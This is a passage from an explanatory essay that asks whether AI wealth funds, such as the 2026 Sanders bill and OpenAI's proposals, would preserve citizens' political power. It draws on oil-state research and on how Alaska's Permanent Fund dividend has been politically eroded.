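# Alaska's and Norway's wealth funds as models for AI wealth funds

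## The AI wealth fund proposals and the argument against them

An AI wealth fund is a proposed public fund that would hold shares in artificial intelligence companies, or draw its money from them, for the benefit of citizens. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed such a fund in a bill, the AI developer OpenAI proposed its own, and OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed a smaller transfer of shares to the government. Supporters often point to the oil funds of Alaska and Norway as proof that the idea works. The comparison also raises the question of whether citizens would keep political power or only receive an income if a government shared AI wealth through a public fund.

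A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned fund that invests public savings in shares, bonds and other assets. Alaska's Permanent Fund, created by a 1976 constitutional amendment, invests part of the state's oil and mineral revenue. It holds more than $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of his bill, and pays each resident an equal yearly cash dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad. It pays no dividend to individuals. Instead, the government spends part of the fund each year through the national budget, up to a limit set by a fiscal rule.

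Much of the money behind both funds is rent, which is the income an owner earns from a scarce asset, such as an oil field, above the cost of production. Political scientists call a state that lives largely on rents rather than taxes on its citizens a rentier state. Citizens' political power here means their ability to replace their rulers, set the fund's rules, and punish a government that ignores them. People can have a large claim on a fund without any of these abilities, just as a child can be the beneficiary of a trust without having any say over the trustee.

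### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax companies in shares instead of cash. Any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute that opposes the bill, gives an example in *An End to AI Competition?*. A company with 100 shares outstanding would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which would reduce the original owners' stake from 100 percent to 50 percent. Those existing shareholders would bear the entire cost.

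Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock given to employees as pay. The fund would receive one new share for each new share that went to anyone else, so issuing stock would not shrink the public's half.

The $200 million threshold counts receipts from AI data centers, from chips and other computing equipment for AI, from advanced robotics, and from developing or selling models whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. That definition includes much more than AI laboratories. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), named Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies it would cover. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

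The bill would put the shares into a trust fund in the Treasury, under a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, but would have to choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

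The commission would also cast the fund's votes. The fund would hold half of every company's voting shares, which carry votes on directors and major decisions. Half is enough to block any decision that requires a majority of all the votes. The commission would elect as many directors as the fund's shares allowed, and those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter. Citizens would not vote on the companies' decisions or on who sits on the commission.

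As for the money, Sanders's office estimated in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is short:

- 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year.
- $350 billion divided among about 342 million people is roughly $1,020 each.

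The release defends the plan by noting that over 100 such funds exist, "from Norway to Alaska — to ensure that ordinary people benefit from national wealth."

The $1,020 is a maximum, and nobody would have a right to it. The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, so no check would go out until Congress voted for it. Direct payments would also have to share the $350 billion with health care, education, housing and the environment. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends that AI companies pay their shareholders, but acknowledged that many of these companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, whoever owns it, so for the public's half to bring in $350 billion, the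 companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends.

In August 2026 the bill had one sponsor and was before the Senate Finance Committee (BillTrack50, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Congressional Research Service warned in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

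### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI published its own plan in a policy document in April 2026. The page that introduces the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, quotes the passage on a Public Wealth Fund in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. It would invest in both AI companies and the wider range of firms that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together who should pay in, and the passage does not say who would hold the votes.

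OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once made a more specific suggestion, according to Gardels: an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If the companies paid in new shares and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. Altman did not accept Sanders's faster route when the two met in June 2026. He said that the public should have equity in AI companies but that 50% was too much, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

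On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had raised the idea of giving the U.S. government a much smaller amount, 5% of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the value of that stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. According to Quartz (2026), Altman wanted Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large American developers to contribute 5% each to a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund, but it was uncertain whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

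With Sanders's 5% payout, the stake in OpenAI alone would pay each American about $6 a year. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave up 5% of its stock instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100 a year.

It is not settled who would own these shares. Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that they might go into a public fund or into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Shares in those accounts would belong to individuals rather than to the public collectively. The shares' voting rights are just as uncertain. Deutscher points to the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions, and notes that officials may or may not want something similar from AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House had released no details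 of its talks as of July.

### Why a fund might preserve consumption and not power

The argument against the model comes from research on oil states, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply a version of it to AI in their essays on an "intelligence curse". The argument has four premises.

1. An AI wealth fund would be part of a shift in state income from citizens' taxes to an asset.
2. A state that finances itself in this way depends less on its citizens.
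3. A state that depends less on its citizens yields them less political power.
4. Payments to citizens do not make up for the lost leverage.

If all four hold, the fund preserves what citizens can consume and not what they can make their government do.

Premise 1 rests on a forecast that AI will shift income from wages to company profits. The U.S. government takes more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and most of that comes out of wages. If AI does more of the work, wages will make up less of the economy and profits more, so the government will have to draw more of its revenue from profits. A fund would be one way to do that. The Sanders fund would not be enough alone, since its $350 billion would equal about a fifteenth of current federal revenue. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence, as of July 2026, that AI had disrupted the labor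 market on a wide scale.

The step from income to dependence in premise 2 is that a government has to look after the source of its income. A government funded by wage taxes needs people to have jobs, report their earnings and comply with the law. A government funded by AI shares needs the companies to prosper, which takes chips, electricity and data centers but perhaps not many workers. Axios wrote in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, and that a government with such a stake has a financial incentive to help the company grow. The government would have the same incentive when deciding whether to restrict one of the company's models.

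Premise 3 is about bargaining. Rulers who needed money from their subjects have often had to give something in return, such as a parliament that approves taxes or an account of how they spent the money. Subjects could demand this because they could threaten to hide their income, refuse to pay, stop working or leave. Those threats lose their force against a government that doesn't need their money or labor. Such a government may still hold elections, but its citizens have less power to stop it from ignoring the results.

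Premise 4 is that a dividend check does not repair the damage. Taxes give citizens leverage because citizens can withhold them, but the government can withhold a dividend. A household that lives on the dividend may even become more cautious about opposing whoever controls it. Under the Sanders bill, that would be Congress, which would decide each year how much of the payout went to individuals.

The argument is only against the claim that sharing the wealth is enough to keep citizens powerful. It doesn't show that citizens would be better off without a fund. If AI moves income from wages to company owners whether or not a country has a fund, people in a country without one could lose both their leverage and the money.

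### The case for common ownership

Defenders of public ownership can accept much of the story about oil and still reject the conclusion. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes in large companies overlook the "civic dividends". In their view, owning something is different from receiving a benefit, and common ownership gives citizens two kinds of power that a welfare payment does not.

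One objection to the argument is political. A dividend is visible, arrives every year, and is the same for everyone, so a government that cuts it takes a known sum from every voter at once, whereas a cut to an ordinary program affects only some people. Citizens who think of the fund as their property also have a reason to watch how the government manages it and to punish politicians who raid it. If they do so reliably, premise 4 is false, because the dividend creates a constituency that can punish the government.

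The companies hold the other kind of power. If AI does make states depend less on their citizens and more on a few firms, then citizens most need control over those firms, and voting shares provide it. A tax takes part of the profits after a company has made its decisions, and a regulator often learns of a decision only once its effects appear. Directors who answer to the public would take part in the decisions themselves, and executives would need the public's votes to keep their jobs. Sanders makes this argument for the bill, saying that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, as Roll Call reported. The bill's findings section also quotes Anthropic's related suggestion that a sovereign wealth fund could "shape the sector's behavior". Private ownership has political effects too, since AI companies can spend money in elections against politicians who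 oppose them.

Of the 2026 proposals, only the Sanders bill gives the public enough votes to block a company's decisions. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights carries one vote in twenty, and OpenAI's fund has no stated voting rule, so defenders of those two plans have to rely mainly on citizens' attachment to their payments.

Even under the Sanders bill, citizens would influence votes at company meetings only through several officials. Congressional leaders would draw up lists of candidates, the president would pick commissioners from them, the Senate would confirm the picks, and the commissioners would vote the shares. A defender would say this is ordinary representative government, which is also how citizens control an army or a central bank. A skeptic would reply that whoever controls the government then controls the shares' votes, so citizens who lost control of the government would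 also lose control of the companies.

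## Whether oil income weakens citizens: cross-country evidence and the Gulf states

Dozens of governments have lived largely on oil for half a century, so oil states are the best available test of premises 2 and 3, that a government with its own income depends less on its citizens and that it then gives them less power. The evidence is fairly strong that oil money has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but there is much less evidence that it takes power from people who already live in a democracy.

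### How oil money could weaken citizens

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the best-known account of how this might work. He developed it in a book, *The Oil Curse* (2012). The account has four steps:

1. A government collects a large income without taxing its people, by selling oil itself or by charging companies to extract it.
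2. It uses the money to keep taxes low and to spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and favors for supporters.
3. People who pay little and receive a lot have less reason to ask where the money goes or to demand a say in how the government spends it.
4. If people demand a say anyway, the government can afford to repress them, and it can pay its soldiers well enough to keep them loyal.

*The Oil Curse* (Ross and Myers 2012), the transcript of a talk about the book of the same name, illustrates the last step with the Arab Spring of 2011. Algeria and Tunisia had similar incomes and cultures, but oil-rich Algeria spent about three times as much per person on its military. When the protests spread, Tunisia's officers abandoned their government and Algeria's did not.

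Secrecy also matters in the later version of the theory. At the time of the talk, about half of the Azerbaijani government's budget went through the state oil company, where parliament could not track it. Taxes help citizens partly because they reveal how much the government collects. *The Political Economy of Petroleum Wealth in Low-Income Countries* (Ross 2012), a paper that condenses the book's arguments, concludes that selling a state oil company and taxing its new owners might not make the government more accountable. Ordinary people would learn little about the government's revenue from a tax on a handful of large corporations.

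The 2001 study tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each country's democracy from 0 to 10. After adjusting for income, religion, past levels of democracy and other factors, Ross estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, an oil field yielding $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points within five years. If the average income were $8,000, the same field would lower it by 0.16 points. Large discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

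Ross then tested the individual steps. If oil harms democracy through low taxes, the estimated effect of oil should shrink once the analysis accounts for taxes. It shrank by 17 percent, compared with 7 percent for government consumption and 6 percent for military spending. All three results fit the theory, but even the largest leaves most of the effect unexplained. The benefit of higher taxes also faded within two or three years. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that the government account for their money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

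Since the trouble starts with the government holding the money, one possible remedy is to give some of it to citizens. Ross and Myers say a dividend like Alaska's has "great promise" because each citizen would have a reason to find out how much the government was collecting. The government would also have less money to misuse. The 2012 paper adds that governments could tax part of the money back, which might lead people to demand more from them.

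But Ross doubts that the idea would work everywhere. A poor state may be unable to pay everyone without fraud, and a government that mismanages its budget may not manage a dividend fund any better. When politicians want the savings in a special fund, they can change its rules, replace its managers or borrow against it. The idea also works only to the extent that money leaves the government's control. If a fund pays out a small part of its returns and politicians direct the rest, the government keeps most of its independent income.

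### Haber and Menaldo's challenge

Ross reported a weakness of his 2001 study in a footnote. Oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used country fixed effects. This method compares each country with itself in other years instead of with other countries, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial history. Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and a simple comparison of the two could wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to oil.

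In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied this method on a much larger scale, to 163 countries with data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, they reasoned, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested the opposite. They also examined individually 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts, while 19 became more democratic as their resource income grew.

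Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much faster. Venezuela's own history cannot show whether it would have become more democratic without oil.

Their other objection was about dates. No country produced much oil before 1918, so more than a century of the data has almost nothing to say about it. Until the 1970s, moreover, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of the profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. If oil weakens citizens by giving governments an independent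 income, the effect should appear only after that change. The yearly rates at which countries became democracies fit this prediction:

| Period | Countries without significant oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over the 22 years of the later period, those rates compound to a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy for a country without oil and a 29 percent chance for an oil producer. Countries with more than $500 of oil income per person had an even lower yearly rate, 0.74 percent. Andersen and Ross also found a harmful effect after 1980 when they kept Haber and Menaldo's fixed effects.

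This is good evidence for premise 2, because the harm seems to come from the government's control of the money and not from the presence of oil. It is not proof, because Andersen and Ross acknowledge that the data on nationalization are too poor to establish that it was the cause, and other things changed at about the same time. For example, many of the new democracies of the 1980s and 1990s were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, far from the largest oil exporters. The regressions adjust for the spread of democracy within regions, but the simple rates in the table do not.

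The size of the effect also depends on when the later period begins. If the period begins after 1980, a large rise in oil income ($2,618 per person per year) lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If the period begins after 1984, the drop is 4.7 points.

Reverse causation, the possibility that dictatorships pump more oil, is a less serious worry because investors tend to avoid badly governed countries, as Ross (2015) points out in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*. Rich democracies have attracted about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as developing countries. This pattern should make oil look better for democracy than it is. The same review describes an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a harmful effect overall.

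### What happens when oil production falls

Another test of the theory is whether countries become more democratic as their oil income falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. It aligned the countries by peak year and compared each one's democracy score with the group's general trend. The scores followed the trend for the ten years before the peak, but fifteen years after it they were about 9 points above the trend on a 100-point scale.

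The 22 countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points, roughly the gap in 2019 between Denmark, ranked first in the world, and Chile, ranked 43rd. The 14 that peaked earlier gained about 8 points, too little to rule out chance.

Other changes after the peak match Ross's steps. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Repression did not increase, and after about a decade it fell sharply.

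The samples are small, and the 20-point gain that the study reports for larger producers is based on six countries. A coup, a war or some other upheaval occurred near the peak in 13 of the 36 countries, although the main result held when Andersen and colleagues left out all 13. The result does not depend on any single country either, but some of the biggest gains are hard to credit to oil. Hungary, for example, became a democracy when communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe.

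The 9 and 13 points also measure progress relative to other oil producers. The group that peaked after 1980 fell behind countries without oil until the peak, then roughly kept pace with them.

The study measured governments' total revenue, not their taxes, so citizens may have gained power because rulers needed to tax them or because rulers could no longer afford as many jobs and subsidies. Either way, citizens gained power when revenue fell, which a permanent fund is supposed to prevent. Most oil-rich states already have funds that smooth their revenue, and Andersen and Ross note that these funds protect political institutions as well as budgets from swings in oil income.

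### Countries that were already democracies

Researchers use the term "political resource curse" for several claims, as Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. It can mean that oil makes countries less democratic, that it helps existing dictatorships last, or that it stabilizes whatever system a country has. The first claim is the most worrying for citizens of a democracy, but the evidence that it holds for democracies is weak. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

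*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) likewise found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies, while autocracies tended to become more autocratic. *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each country that found oil with a weighted average of countries that had resembled it before the discovery. The effects varied widely, but countries that were firmly democratic beforehand did not become less democratic.

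These findings are less reassuring than they look. In *Crude Democracy*, Dunning points out that Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States are rich in natural resources but don't depend on them. Their governments still get most of their revenue from taxes on people and businesses, as Norway's did even while it built up its oil fund. Their experience therefore doesn't show what happens when a democracy stops needing its citizens' taxes.

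Dunning also argues that oil money can protect a democracy. In a very unequal country, the rich have reason to fear elections because a poor majority may vote to tax them heavily. If the government can pay for schools and clinics with oil revenue, the rich have less to lose from democracy and less reason to support a coup. Dunning uses this argument to explain why Venezuela stayed a democracy for decades after 1958 while soldiers took power in many neighboring countries.

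Venezuela's later history supports the opposite view. Hugo Chávez took office when oil prices were very low, and prices then rose almost tenfold. Ross and Myers describe how, during the boom, he weakened the checks on his power, used the state oil company to fund unrelated projects and stopped publishing information about the company's budget. Both accounts may be right, because oil money can make elections less threatening to the rich and also make an elected president harder to restrain. Dunning's argument concerns whether democracy survives, not whether ordinary citizens have much leverage within it.

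Most of this research compares whole countries, where many things change together. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) instead reports an experiment in an Indonesian district. Some participants were led to think of the local government's money as their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who had taxes in mind were more willing to monitor the government and act against incumbents. This is direct evidence for the link between taxes and citizens' demands, but the experiment measured short-term responses in one district, and governments may not concede to such demands.

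### Generous benefits in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies come closest to the outcome that critics of AI wealth funds fear. Their citizens pay no personal income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and can often count on a government job, yet they have little say over who governs them. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied on local merchants for money and had to listen to them. Jill Crystal's study of the two countries, which Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, oil-rich governments responded by promising vast new subsidies and free food.

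Not every ruler with oil income spends it generously on citizens, however. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explore why by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two small autocracies with large oil incomes for their size. Oman built a broad system of public services. In Equatorial Guinea, most of the population remained poor, although government spending rose by 800 percent between 2001 and 2009, according to Ross, and the government published almost nothing about its budget.

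Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to whether rulers faced a threat from a mass movement. In the 1960s a rebellion broke out in Dhofar, in southern Oman, and Marxists who wanted to overthrow the monarchy came to lead it. The sultan had spent very little on his people. His son Qaboos deposed him in 1970 with British help, fought the rebels, and began building schools, clinics and roads across the country. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have faced coup plots but no comparable mass movement.

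Eibl and Hertog reached the same conclusion from a wider statistical comparison. Rebel movements were followed by more generous welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government. Separatist movements had no such effect.

This is a problem for any version of premise 2 that considers only taxes. The sultan did not need Omanis' money, but he needed them not to join the rebels. People can therefore have leverage over a government that does not tax them, as long as they can threaten its survival. In Oman, that leverage won people schools and hospitals but not the power to replace the sultan. The benefits outlasted the rebellion by decades, and the monarchy kept control. The case supports premise 4 more than it contradicts it, because rulers can use benefits to stop people from seeking power.

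### Kuwait's fund and its parliament

Kuwait fits the theory less well than any other Gulf state, because for decades it had both oil wealth and an elected parliament with real power. It set up an investment board for its oil money in 1953, which makes its sovereign wealth fund the oldest in the world. Its 1962 constitution created a National Assembly with 50 elected members. The emir chose the prime minister, but the Assembly could reject laws, question ministers in public and vote to remove them. Members often used these powers to press for more benefits, including relief for citizens' personal debts.

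Fear of Iraq helps to explain why Kuwait's ruling family shared power. Iraq claimed Kuwait as its own territory in 1961, just before the family agreed to the constitution. As in Oman, the rulers needed their citizens' loyalty even though they did not need their taxes. The emir closed the Assembly in 1986. While in exile during the Iraqi occupation, the family promised Kuwaitis that it would return to the constitution, and the emir restored the Assembly in 1992, after a foreign coalition had driven Iraq out.

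However, the Assembly could not stop an emir from suspending it, as one had from 1976 to 1981. On May 10, 2024, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved it again, suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and took over its powers together with his cabinet. Members of the Assembly had blocked the government from taking on new debt since 2017. With the Assembly dissolved, the government authorized new borrowing by decree in 2025. Kuwaitis had no income tax to withhold in protest. The fund continued to invest for them, and the state continued to pay their salaries.

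## How much control Alaskans and Norwegians have over their funds

Premise 4, that payments do not make up for lost leverage, is easier to test in Alaska and Norway than in the Gulf, because Alaskans and Norwegians can vote out their governments. People can have a payment, a say over a fund's rules or power over the government without having the other two. Alaskans have received a payment every year since 1982 but have not been able to stop politicians from shrinking it. Norwegians receive no payment, and their parliament controls both the fund's rules and its money.

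### What Alaska's constitution protects

In 1976 Alaska was about to receive a lot of oil money. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of it for later generations and keep politicians from wasting it, according to Justice Winfree's (2017) opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, a state supreme court case on the dividend. That year voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and certain other mineral payments into the Permanent Fund. The amendment does not cover taxes on oil production, although an earlier draft did.

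The amendment lets the state invest the fund's savings, called the principal, but not spend them. Changing that would require another amendment, approved by two thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The fund's earnings go to the general fund, the state's main account, "unless otherwise provided by law." The amendment does not mention a dividend.

The legislature created the dividend later, by ordinary law. Its first version, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down for treating residents unequally. Equal payments of $1,000 began in 1982, under a formula with three steps:

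1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of the total.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned $4 billion every year, for example, it would earn $20 billion over five years. Twenty-one percent of that would be $4.2 billion, and residents would share half of it, or $2.1 billion.

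### How politicians gained control of the earnings

Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so a fall in oil prices quickly causes a budget deficit. In 1999 Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators wanted to cover the deficit with some of the fund's earnings and asked voters for their opinion. The ballot question, which Must Read Alaska's *Way-back machine* reprints, concerned only earnings left over after the state paid dividends and protected the fund against inflation. The plan also ruled out a personal income tax.

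Voters rejected the proposal by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83 percent to 17 percent, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (1999). About 42 percent of registered voters took part. *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, a Reuters report in Deseret News, described the vote as a refusal to accept smaller checks, despite the wording of the question. The result was not legally binding, but the state did not begin using the earnings regularly for its budget until almost two decades later.

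Oil prices collapsed again after 2014. In May 2016 the legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker cut that to $695.65 million with a veto, and each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but when they met in July they did not vote on an override.

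State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" had allowed the legislature to commit the earnings to dividends permanently, so the payment needed no yearly vote and the governor could not veto it. But another clause of the constitution bars the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose. Its drafters wanted legislators to weigh every program against the others each year.

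The state replied that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out of it, and the court agreed. A 1976 legislative report had mentioned a dividend only as one way future legislatures might use the earnings. Winfree found no sign that voters had expected to let politicians commit the income in advance. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for the dividend every year, and the governor can veto the appropriation. Sanders's dividend would have a similar weakness, since Congress would have to vote for it every year.

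In 2018 the legislature limited its yearly draw from the fund's earnings to 5.25 percent of the fund's average market value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years (Alaska Legislature, *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26*, 2018). Averaging keeps one bad year in the markets from causing a sudden cut. The rate was to fall to 5 percent in July 2021 (Alaska Department of Law, review of the bill for the governor, 2018). For fiscal year 2026, the average was $75.98 billion and the draw was $3.8 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Alaska Permanent Fund* (2025).

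Legislators can change this fiscal rule as easily as any other law. In March 2026, Alaska's Senate Finance Committee introduced *Senate Bill No. 274* (2026) to set new percentages.

The 2018 law also left open the main dispute, which is how to split the draw between dividends and public services. Earlier versions had fixed the split, but the final version dropped it and kept the old dividend formula, as Daniel McDonald reported in the Delta Discovery, an Alaskan newspaper. Alaska now has one law that limits what the state can take from the fund and another whose formula produces a larger dividend than legislators are willing to pay, so they set the dividend each year in the budget.

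### How Alaska divided the money in 2026

The dividend that Alaskans received in October 2026 came out of the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in July. The draw for that year was $3,996.9 million, according to the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *FY2027 Fiscal Summary* (2026). The Alaska Legislature's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) gives the amount for dividends at each stage of the budget:

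| Stage | Amount for dividends | Share of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's request | $2,365.9 million | 59% |
| House of Representatives | $992.4 million | 25% |
| Final budget | $674.1 million | 17% |

The final budget left 83 percent of the draw, about $3.3 billion, for other state spending. Residents' share may be even smaller than 17 percent. In *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the governor's office expected to pay the $1,000 dividend to nearly 600,000 people, for a total of just under $600 million, or 15 percent of the draw. The extra $200 for energy relief came from unexpected oil revenue, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

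Governor Mike Dunleavy requested a dividend based on the old formula, but together with his other proposed spending it would have left a deficit of $1.15 billion. The House instead chose a $1,500 dividend and passed its budget by 21 votes to 19 (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The Senate cut the dividend to $1,000.

Residents still benefit from the money they don't receive as dividends, because it pays for schools, police and other services that they would otherwise have to fund through taxes. But the choice between a smaller dividend and a new tax affects rich and poor residents differently. Everyone receives the same dividend, so a $1,000 cut takes 5 percent of the income of someone who earns $20,000 a year and 0.5 percent of the income of someone who earns $200,000. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that the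 state uses withheld dividends to spare richer residents, nonresidents and oil companies from paying for the government. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but these figures support his argument. The residents who most need the dividend may not have the most influence over its size.

The draw from Alaska's fund makes up about 59 percent of the revenue that the state's legislators can spend freely. By that measure, the state depends more on its fund than on its taxpayers, so the argument against AI wealth funds fits Alaska better than Norway.

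### Whether the dividend creates defenders of the fund

Hammond's supporters have long claimed that the dividend protects the fund, because people who receive a check will punish politicians who raid it. The 1999 vote, in which voters overruled the governor and most of the legislature by five to one, supports this claim. Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, and Walker, who had cut it, dropped his reelection campaign shortly before the election.

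Events since then support them less. Alaskans who wanted the full dividend did not get it even with a governor on their side, because the legislature kept paying less than the formula required. The payment in 2026 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices have more than tripled. According to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026), Walker ran for governor again in 2026 on a plan to end the dividend in exchange for a single payment of $10,000. He lost, but politicians had once hardly dared to touch the dividend, and now a former governor could campaign openly to abolish it.

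Protecting the dividend also does not necessarily protect the fund. The state draws on a separate account of spendable earnings for both dividends and public services. At the start of fiscal year 2019, that account held $12.9 billion beyond what the state had already committed. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation calculated that by fiscal year 2025 the account was $0.4 billion short of the state's commitments. If it ran out, the state could not use the fund to pay for dividends or services, however large the principal was. Voters who demand bigger dividends without accepting new taxes or lower spending push the account closer to running out.

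The corporation's trustees want to merge the two accounts and have the constitution limit the annual draw. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat who will succeed the Republican Dunleavy, also wants to amend the fund's constitutional rules. Keithley opposes a merger without other changes because it would let the state keep spending in years of poor earnings by taking money that the constitution now protects. He would support a merger only if the same amendment guaranteed residents a share of the draw and capped state spending.

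A bipartisan group of legislators that Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead in 2021 recommended working toward giving residents half of the draw. In 2026, half of the draw would have been about $2 billion, three times what residents received. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional guarantee as part of a compromise that also changed the formula and raised new revenue.

Alaskans have the most control over the fund's principal, because politicians can't spend it without the approval of a majority of voters. The principal has survived for fifty years, and the fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Voters can't veto how the earnings are divided.

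There is little evidence that the dividend makes people more active citizens. Nearly all Alaskans receive it at the same time, so researchers have no similar group without it to help them test whether it raises turnout or changes attitudes to taxes. They can compare Alaska with other states, but they then have to separate the dividend's effects from those of everything else that is unusual about Alaska. Recent turnout figures are even harder to interpret because of a measure that voters passed in 2016, listed in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Measures*. The state now registers people to vote when they apply for a dividend unless they opt out, so any rise in turnout since then could come from easier registration rather than the money.

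Alaska's elections remain competitive even though its government barely taxes its people. That counts somewhat against the strongest version of premise 3. But Alaska is part of a larger democracy. Its residents pay federal taxes, federal courts can overrule its government, and no governor could cancel elections as the emir of Kuwait did. So we can't infer from Alaska whether voters could keep their power over a national government that got its revenue from a fund.

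### How Norway's parliament controls the fund

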